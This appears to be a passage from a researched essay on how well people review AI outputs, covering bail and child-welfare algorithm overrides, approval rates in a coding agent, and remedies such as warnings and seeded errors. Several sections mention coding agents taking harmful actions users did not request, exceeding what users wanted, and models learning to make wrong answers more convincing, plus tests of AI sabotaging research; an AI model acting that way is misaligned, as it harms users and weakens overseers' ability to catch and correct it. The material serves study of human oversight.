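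Other groups say they check less. In a survey of over 1,000 employed American adults by the résumé company Resume Now, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026). Reported checking was even lower in a 2025 survey of the general public by the consultancy EY. In that survey, 24% of respondents in the United States and 31% worldwide said they reviewed AI output, according to The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output*.

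These surveys asked different questions, and "verify" can mean anything from glancing at a number to recalculating it, so they don't show that engineers are three or four times as careful as other people. A wrong load calculation has worse consequences than a badly written holiday caption, so engineers have more reason to check. They may also have more reason to say they check, because their profession expects it.

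People's opinions of AI often imply that they should check it more than they say they do. HR Dive describes a survey by the vendor Connext in which only 37% of respondents said AI was right without fixes most of the time, but just 28% said it needed attention almost every time. Someone who finds AI right only sometimes, and can't tell in advance when, should check every output that matters. There was a similar gap among students in a survey by King's College London, where 85% of those who used AI had found problems with its output, but fewer than half said they regularly checked it (Times Higher Education, *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content*, 2026).

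Respondents can report only the errors they noticed, so a person who never checks may sincerely say that her AI tool makes few mistakes. Even someone who reads every output can accept most of the wrong ones. The Los Angeles court attorneys had to check every request for a default judgment but still approved some with serious defects.

Doubt about AI doesn't reliably make people resist it. The Greek teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague but changed its harsh mark less than a colleague's. Few of the doctors who listened to heart sounds mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, even though their trust ratings had fallen.

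People can also become more confident in their answers while those answers get worse. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi (2026), in which 3,132 people answered hard questions with the option of saying "I don't know". When an AI offered deliberately wrong hints, people chose that option far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Real AI systems are not always wrong, so the loss of accuracy is exaggerated.

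### What a reviewer can vouch for

People are still the best source on their own expectations, worries and working habits. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked roughly 135 prescribers how organisations and individuals should share responsibility when AI prescribes medicine, which can't be learned from a log of accepted prescriptions. Surveys can also uncover practices that managers don't see. In the Resume Now survey, 15% of workers said they had used AI tools without telling their manager. Scientists in Anthropic's interviews said that checking AI results often took as much time as the AI had saved, so employers have reason to find out whether reviewers have enough time.

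A review is independent of an AI's recommendation if the reviewer would have reached the same decision had the AI recommended something else. That is a causal claim, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that causal claims need randomisation and that surveys can establish only correlations.

A reviewer can truthfully say that she opened the data, reran the calculation or considered another method, and a supervisor can verify some of this. But she can't observe what she would have done if the advice had been different. An organisation could estimate this for its reviewers as a group by withholding the AI's advice on a random sample of cases, as the sepsis researchers did. An organisation that certified the farm analysts' work from their own ratings would have counted about half of them as using mainly their own judgement, although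 the agent had influenced those analysts about as much as the others.

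## Records from systems in use

Courts and child-welfare offices that use AI tools have records of thousands of decisions made by professionals. Unlike most experiments, these records cover decisions with real stakes, made by people who have used the tool for months or years, and the tool's errors occur at their actual rate. But the records rarely contain the right answer, and the outcome may be visible for only one of the possible decisions. For example, if a defendant is kept in jail, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for his court date if released. Offices also don't usually assign AI advice at random, so researchers look for accidents that had a similar effect.

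### A fault in a child-welfare tool

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied one such accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool for its child-welfare hotline staff, who decide which calls to investigate. The tool scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

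A fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so some families got scores that were too high or too low. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right.

Staff used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls before and after its introduction, but among cases that a correct score would have flagged as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also resisted some of the wrong scores. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged wrongly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except in the highest band.

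"Wrong" here means different from the score the model would have given with the right inputs, and even a correctly calculated score can be inaccurate for a family. The investigations are a partial check. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others. This check isn't available for calls that staff didn't investigate.

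The gap between 66% and 57% is also modest. Staff overrode 43% of the wrong flags and somewhat less than 34% of the right ones. Judged by the corrected flag alone, most overrides would have been improvements only if at least 40% of the flags were wrong. That standard is too strict because the county didn't expect staff to follow the score in every case. A worker may also have to consider what the caller said or whether someone has just investigated the family.

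De-Arteaga and colleagues also could not tell how far the wrong flags swayed staff, because they could not recreate the faulty scores for the period before the tool was introduced. They therefore had no way to measure how often staff would have investigated the same kinds of cases without a flag.

They suggest two reasons why staff caught errors. Workers could still consult the call and the county's records, where the information was correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who started after it was introduced might do less well. The fault was also easier to catch because staff had information that the tool lacked. If the tool had weighed correct information badly, staff could not have found the error so easily from the records.

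### Judges who override bail recommendations

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about overrides. They analysed 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The law directs these judges to release most defendants before trial while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. A report on each defendant gives two risk scores and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

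A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did. An override made for that reason reflects a difference in policy and isn't evidence of how well she predicts misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

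Comparing a judge with the algorithm is difficult because the algorithm would have released some people whom she detained, and how they would have behaved is unknown. Suppose she released 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them missed court or were arrested again. The algorithm would have released 70 of the same people, including ten of the 14, plus ten defendants whom she kept in jail. The algorithm's total would be between 10 and 20, compared with her 14, depending on how many of those ten would have missed court or been arrested again. Based only on such best and worst cases, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

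The way the court assigns judges solves much of this problem. Assignment is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place, so different judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, while others release fewer. For each score cutoff, the researchers measured how the misconduct rate among released defendants below the cutoff varied with the judge's release rate for that group. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if judges followed the algorithm and released everyone below the cutoff.

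By this method, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants, but differed in how they used information that it didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted to unrelated events, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

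A court might want to let only the skilled judges override the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show which judges those are. The estimates also depend on extending the trend correctly and on misconduct being the right measure of a good decision. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other ways of extending the trend and other definitions of misconduct, so those choices are less likely to explain the result.

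The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared people's responses to right and wrong scores, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared people's decisions with those of the algorithm alone. Reviewers can notice some errors and still do worse overall than if they had accepted every output. The reviewers also had different information. Hotline staff had the call and hundreds of pieces of data, while the judges generally decided from a short report before a hearing of less than five minutes.

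### The cost of disagreeing

People may follow a recommendation because it protects them, whether or not they think it is accurate. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For instance, a judge may find it easier to defend releasing someone who then commits a crime if the algorithm recommended release.

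Elections also affect how often judges follow algorithmic recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before a competitive election. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Their reliance on the algorithm varied with public scrutiny, although the algorithm was no more reliable during the campaign.

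*Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a larger change in a tool that American officers use when deciding whether to detain immigrants. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release, and its recommendations to detain became much more common. Officers became only slightly more likely to override those recommendations, and their supervisors offset that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

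A tool that never recommends release can't help an officer tell which people could safely go free. If officers had been following the tool only when they agreed with its recommendations, they should have started overriding it far more often once it stopped recommending release. But they may have taken the change as a new policy from above, so their override rate can't show whether they were trusting a prediction or obeying an instruction.

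### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

Software agents produce much larger records, because they can ask for permission many times an hour. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%.

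These logs record whether a user clicked "approve", but not whether she read the request first. The clearest cases of approval without reading are those in which she has told the agent to stop asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

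Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit. People who have turned off approval requests can no longer refuse them, so interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months probably liked the agent from the start, so the figures may partly reflect who keeps using it.

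A higher interruption rate doesn't prove that people catch more errors, because users also interrupt for other reasons. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Accident reports show how review can fail, but not how often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code. People don't report automatic approvals that cause no harm, so these numbers can't show how risky automatic approval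 is.

### What a high approval rate leaves open

The rates at which people reject an AI's output vary widely, even among the same people using the same system.

| Output | Share that people rejected |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" flags on child-welfare calls | 34% |
| Recommendations to release a defendant | 12% |
| Recommendations to detain a defendant | 54% |
| Claude Code's requests to take an action | 3% |
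| Claude Code's plans for a task | 39% |

None of these figures measures how many of the rejections were right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and a user approves 97% and rejects 30. She is an excellent reviewer if those 30 include all five dangerous requests, but if she picks them at random, she will usually miss all five. A user who rejects only the five dangerous requests does better still, although her approval rate of 99.5% looks worse.

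A high approval rate doesn't prove over-reliance, because most requests may be harmless. Even a rate that matches the share of safe requests doesn't prove good calibration. A rising rate doesn't prove growing trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

Measuring what users miss requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

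Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all requests. If testers refused harmless requests at that rate, they were almost six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one early on, and less than twice as likely later. This comparison is rough because it combines two groups of people, but it suggests that testers could hardly tell dangerous requests from harmless ones by the end.

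Real users may be more careful than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the results to justify making the automated check the default on several of its plans, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Its evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also leave out unflagged sessions, so a mode that triggers more flags for trivial reasons will appear to have a lower share of serious harm.

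The automated check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action. The experiment with testers suggests that few people review that carefully for long.

### What the law expects of a reviewer

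Article 14 of the European AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

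Awareness of automation bias does not guarantee that reviewers will resist it. The fact-checkers in the experiment at Google DeepMind read a warning with every display and still followed wrong verdicts. A company could train its reviewers about the bias, give them a working override button and still not know how many errors they catch.

American rules have a similar weakness, according to Spatola, who writes that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are strengthening their rules on government AI with measures such as impact assessments and human review. Such rules tend to address whether a person can intervene before a decision is final, but not whether she has the time and information to find a reason to. Spatola warns that governments may assume that a person is exercising judgement just because she is present.

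Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, questions a more basic assumption behind rules on human oversight, that people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes. He argues that the evidence shows they mostly can't, and that the rules therefore do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

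The bail study supports him, since most judges' overrides made decisions worse. The child-welfare study is a partial exception, because staff resisted some wrong scores. An agency could not learn from either result how its own reviewers will do with its own tool, which is a reason to require that evidence in advance.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way developers design agents makes oversight worse over time. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals. The agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than they can read them, and interrupts them with requests until they stop paying attention. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony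 of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could also affect the agent through training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, a tired user who approves a fluent summary teaches the system to write fluent summaries, much as raters' approval can teach a model to make its wrong answers more convincing. They don't claim to have observed this effect.

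They also answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions in a sequence that she has to follow as it happens. Agents are also changing faster than people can adjust to them.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They agree that these would help, but users rarely study the details, and no display can cure exhaustion after hours of approvals.
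- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They answer that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that training on users' preferences can reward the very qualities that make people less sceptical.

The evidence is stronger for fatigue than for lost skill. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a single session went on, which is consistent with fatigue, but a tester who misses a command after 50 requests may spot it the next morning. Much of the paper's evidence on lasting decline among people who use AI agents comes from developers' accounts of their own experience or from research on other kinds of automation. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt it more often than less experienced users do, which fits poorly with a steady loss of engagement but has several possible explanations.

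Mitchell and colleagues argue for keeping human review because nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to be able to intervene while it runs. De-Arteaga and colleagues also want to keep people involved, because any system can develop a technical fault, and a fully automated hotline would have acted on every wrong score for as long as the fault lasted. An average taken while a system is working normally, like the one in the bail study, reflects little of that protection.

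This argument depends on the reviewer having information that the system lacks, and enough time to use it. Hotline staff had both, but a programmer who has to approve a one-line command for the fiftieth time that day may have neither. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This leaves reviewers with fewer, more important requests, but Anthropic's experiment with testers didn't measure whether people catch more errors when requests are rare.

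## Trials of ways to make deference follow reliability

A remedy for over-reliance can make a reviewer defer less to all outputs, right or wrong, or it can help her tell the wrong ones from the right ones. Either way she accepts fewer wrong outputs, so researchers also have to count the right outputs she rejects to find out which change took place.

The earlier formula for final accuracy shows how many of these rejections a remedy can afford. Suppose it lowers the share of wrong outputs that she accepts by *Δm* and the share of right outputs that she accepts by *Δh*. If *r* is the AI's accuracy and *q* is her accuracy on the cases she redoes, her results improve only if

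*q(1−r)·Δm > (1−q)r·Δh*

If an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer gets 60% of the cases she redoes right, a remedy improves her results only if it raises the share of wrong outputs she rejects by more than six times as much as the share of right outputs she rejects. For example, she breaks even if she rejects 30 more of every 100 wrong outputs and five more of every 100 right ones. A remedy that raises both shares equally makes her results worse whenever the AI is more accurate than she is.

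### Warnings and accuracy figures

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this in three experiments. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue samples. An AI's suggestion appeared above each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 of them and wrong on all ten that had one particular mix, such as 40% dark and 60% light cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

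The researchers included the final part because people can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports an experiment with 199 people. Those who used the AI misclassified 35% of the samples on which it was wrong, compared with 6% for those who worked alone. After the AI was removed, the first group still misclassified 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for the second.

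In the first of the 2026 experiments, each of 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people, some read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The middle column of results covers mirror-image samples (60% dark cells instead of 40%, or the reverse), on which the AI was right. The figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.

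| Experiment and message | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on mirror-image samples, where it was right | Errors on the first kind of sample after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 2: warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
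| 3: warning, but never any AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

The messages reduced over-reliance without measurably increasing errors where the AI was right. They probably made people look at the sample, which was enough to reveal the right answer. In the hotel-review task, where people working alone did little better than guessing, the same warning might only have made them warier.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The warning reduced errors by about 12 points in the second experiment but only three in the third, which was a planned replication. A rough calculation combining the two gives a reduction of nine points, with a margin of error of about seven. Even with the warning, people in the third experiment made about four errors in 60 samples, twice as many as people who never had the AI.

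Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning also protected people from inheriting the AI's errors. Their evidence from the third experiment is that the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the nine-point gap between them has a margin of error of the same size. The gap was larger in the second experiment, which makes some protection likely.

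They also recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. But the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, and earlier research by Kim and Song, which they cite, found no difference between the two wordings. In that research, people given either figure trusted the AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations than people given neither.

People can also know an AI's overall accuracy and still miss its errors. Students who had read no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates. Yet they followed its wrong suggestions more often than any other group.

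A general warning has the same limitation as the label "AI", since it applies equally to every output. It can also lower trust in a model that doesn't warrant the warning. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with a warning about bias.

### Where the system fails

A reviewer can make better use of information that differs between cases. If participants in the tissue experiments had read that the AI mislabels samples with 40% dark cells, they could have ignored its advice on those ten samples and accepted it on the other 50. An organisation can learn such patterns only by testing the system on many cases with known answers, and it has to repeat the tests when the developer changes the model.

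A confidence figure for each output can serve the same purpose. Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, ten of them wrong, and gives 30 outputs low confidence. If those 30 include eight of the ten errors, a reviewer can find most of the errors by checking only the low-confidence outputs.

She should still not reject all 30. The AI is right on 22 of them (73%), and if she gets only 60% right when she redoes them, replacing all 30 answers would lower the total from 90 right answers to 86. She can use the figure to choose which answers to check, but she still needs a way to find the errors among them. In the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, for example, people who saw a verdict with its confidence did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

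### Judging first and other forced pauses

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by making them answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such designs can reduce over-reliance. But in a later study, doctors who classified each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer accepted no fewer of its wrong answers than doctors who saw it immediately.

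Practice without the AI doesn't seem to protect people either. In another of Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments, 99 people classified 40 tissue samples alone and then 40 with the AI. They misclassified 7% of the critical samples when working alone, but 37% when the AI suggested the wrong answer. The rate was also 37% among people who had the AI from the start. About four in five participants in the experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

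This does not directly test judging first, in which the reviewer commits to an answer on each case before seeing the AI's suggestion. But inherited errors could weaken that method too. After working with a biased system for some time, a reviewer may repeat its mistakes in her first answers, as happened in the dengue experiment. She may then take the AI's agreement as confirmation.

Judging first may also make a reviewer keep her own answer and reject correct advice, as people often did in the experiments Berger and colleagues analysed. The method also takes as long as doing the whole task unaided, so it loses most of the time an AI might save.

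A shorter pause takes less of a reviewer's time, but research on visual search suggests that it may not achieve much. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as tumours are in mammograms and weapons in luggage. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to prevent this. Making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate the effect. It disappeared when people had to point to the item most like a target, but returned when they then had to decide whether that item was a target. A reviewer who has to name the weakest claim in an AI's summary might likewise pick out a false claim and still approve it.

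Forced pauses also slow down work that a reviewer can judge well. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, propose adjusting the pauses to the reviewer's expertise. The AI would interrupt a computer scientist rarely when she asks about programming and often when she asks about law. They argue that professionals may not notice when a question falls just outside their field, although earlier designs assume that people know when they lack expertise.

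In a pilot test with four language models, the interventions mostly followed the user profile. With the profile of a language-technology expert, the system intervened on one of 30 computing questions and all 30 medical and legal ones. With the profile of a literature professor, it intervened on all 30 computing questions. Yang and Ma tested only which questions triggered interventions, so the results don't show whether people would catch more errors.

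### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. They also cite the pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, whereas clickable sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. A flaw in the AI's reasoning may be harder to find than an error that can be checked against a source, because the reader may have to solve the problem herself first.

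A reviewer's decision to check an AI's answer depends partly on how long checking takes. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, a missed error takes an hour to fix later, and redoing a case takes ten minutes and catches every error. Redoing each case saves only three minutes on average (5% of an hour), so it isn't worthwhile. But suppose the AI also quotes the passage behind its answer, and reading that passage exposes 80% of errors. Each check then takes one minute and saves 2.4 on average. An explanation can therefore change whether checking is worthwhile, even for a reviewer who could already do the task.

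For reviewers' deference to follow the AI's reliability, the evidence they see has to help them spot wrong answers as well as confirm right ones. A justification that takes 12 minutes to follow would take longer to check than the case would take to redo. A highlighted region on an X-ray may take a second to look at, but it helps little if it looks equally suspicious whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

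### Seeded errors at airports

None of these remedies measures how well a particular reviewer works. An organisation can estimate this by seeding, which means mixing outputs with known mistakes into her normal work and recording what share of them she accepts. That share is an estimate of *m*, her acceptance rate for wrong outputs. Her acceptance rate for outputs known to be right gives *h*.

Airports have long used seeding for baggage checks. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to images of passengers' bags, and the system records how many each baggage screener spots. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that European rules require many airports to set a minimum detection rate. Screeners who fall below it must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.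 At the European airport in the study, screeners spotted 88% of the projected threats on average.

The system also gives frequent feedback to screeners, who almost never encounter a real bomb. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with the system than at airports without it, and found the work more engaging.

The airport score measures only the share of threats that screeners catch, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. For reviewers of AI outputs, the share of right outputs they reject matters too. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of the errors of a 90%-accurate system and are right on 60% of the cases they redo. Their review improves the results only if they reject wrong outputs more than six times as often as right ones. A reviewer who rejects 5% of right outputs has a ratio of 16, so her review helps. If the other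 rejects 20%, her ratio is four, and the organisation would do better to accept every output without review.

### Whether seeding makes people catch more errors

Becker and colleagues tested whether seeds improve performance as well as measure it. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. They saw 150 ordinary displays, 30 of which contained a target. In a separate block, the researchers added 50 seeds, each containing a target, to the same kind of sequence. One letter appeared in 80% of the seeds and the other in 20%. The table covers only the ordinary displays.

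| Target | Found without seeds | Found with seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in 80% of the seeds | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter in 20% of the seeds | 66.9% | 69.9% (not a significant change) |

Students reported an absent target less than 2% of the time, with or without seeds, so the improvement did not come from a general readiness to say yes. But a T is unmistakable once seen, whereas a reviewer may study a doubtful sentence in an AI's summary and still not know whether it is wrong. Seeds could cause more false alarms in that kind of work.

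The benefit also depended on what the seeds looked like. In an experiment with 160 students, a letter that never appeared in the seeds was no easier to find than before. Eye tracking of 32 people showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the frequently seeded letter, so seeds mainly taught people what to look for. If a hospital seeded AI-written notes only with wrong doses, its doctors might get better at spotting wrong doses but no better at spotting omitted allergies.

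About half of the 81 students received feedback after each seed, with a red circle around the target. Seeds helped about equally with and without feedback, which suggests that people responded to seeing more targets. Students who received feedback found more targets overall (75% compared with 68%), but their advantage was not measurably smaller in the block without seeds, so it may partly reflect a difference between the groups. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because people can't learn from a target they never noticed.

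### Seeding AI outputs

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes seeding for people who use AI at work. In its example, doctors send patients emails drafted by an AI. The system would occasionally insert a small but important medical mistake into a draft and block that email from going out. A doctor who tried to send it would learn of the mistake immediately, and repeatedly failing to catch such mistakes could lead to a training course.

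A manager can produce such mistakes by editing outputs or by secretly instructing the model to make them. After Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini such instructions, it wrongly answered a medical question that it normally got right, and its explanation was convincing. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) used a similar method to test tools that help people notice errors in a model's edits. It alternated between normal instructions and ones that asked for subtle factual errors, aiming for equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate edits.

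Hunter and colleagues report no results from drills, but they outline a trial with about 150 medical students. One group would answer questions alone, a second with AI advice, and a third with the same advice plus one or two seeded errors and feedback on them. If the third group followed bad advice less often than the second but scored lower overall, the drill would have replaced over-reliance with under-reliance.

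Anthropic ran a large test of seeding as a way to measure reviewers, planting a dangerous command in each coding session. Because each tester saw only one such command, the results could measure the group's performance but could not be used to identify which testers were good reviewers.

### How many seeds a reviewer needs

Suppose an organisation wants to distinguish a reviewer who catches 50% of errors from one who catches 80%. It plants the same number of errors, or seeds, in the outputs each one reviews and sets a pass mark. If the seeds are equally hard to catch and each result is independent of the others, the binomial distribution gives the chance that the weaker reviewer passes by luck or the stronger one fails by luck.

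| Seeds | Pass mark | Chance that the 50% reviewer passes | Chance that the 80% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 26% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 28 | 19 | 4% | 4% |

It takes 28 seeds to bring both chances below 5%. At the rate Hunter and colleagues suggest for doctors' emails, one in a thousand, that means 28,000 emails, or 560 working days for a doctor who sends 50 a day. Seeds that rare might keep doctors alert, but assessing any one doctor with them would take too long. An organisation could pool the results to judge a whole department, or seed one output in 50, so that the same doctor would see 28 seeds in 28 working days.

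It also needs to estimate how often she rejects right outputs, which it can do from her ordinary work. Suppose she reviews 1,000 outputs from a system that is right about 95% of the time and rejects 60. A second reviewer then has to check only those 60. If 30 of them were right, the first reviewer has rejected about 3% of the roughly 950 right outputs.

### Seeds that differ from real errors

A reviewer's score on seeded errors is useful only if it predicts how well they catch real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threats. About a third looked artificial or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of threats among loose items in trays and 8% of those in bags. Screeners who learn to spot the projection could score well without finding more real weapons. The researchers argue that the system still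 works because two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

Tests that plant errors in scientific papers have run into similar problems. These tests measure AI reviewers, but the quality of the planted errors would matter just as much in tests of human reviewers. The first errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) were so basic that models found them immediately. Harder errors often required deleting something, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) spreads its errors over several copies of each paper, with only a few in each, because real papers rarely contain many at once. It also includes a clean copy to count false alarms.

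Some seeded errors may not be real errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 of its own seeded errors and judged 33 to be valid, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. With 28 seeded errors of that quality, a perfect reviewer who accepted every doubtful one would score about 82%.

An organisation could instead reuse real mistakes its AI has made. These would look natural, but someone has already caught them, so they are probably easier to catch than the ones nobody noticed. Errors that a model makes on instruction may be harder to catch than natural ones, because they are meant to be convincing. To find out how well either kind represents real errors, the organisation would have to recheck a random sample of accepted outputs thoroughly and compare the results.

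Seeding also makes a reviewer see errors more often. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and one output in 50 is a seed, about 3% of the outputs she sees will be wrong. That may keep her alert, but her score then measures how well she reviews with seeds present, and it might not hold if seeding stopped. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a similar point about controlled tests in which an AI tries to sabotage research. These tests measure what an organisation's oversight could catch, which is not quite the same as what it catches in practice.

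Hunter and colleagues warn that an error seeded for a drill could reach a patient, that staff may become anxious if they expect to be tricked at any moment, and that some may switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. Where mistakes would be too dangerous, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they would run drills only in a separate training environment.

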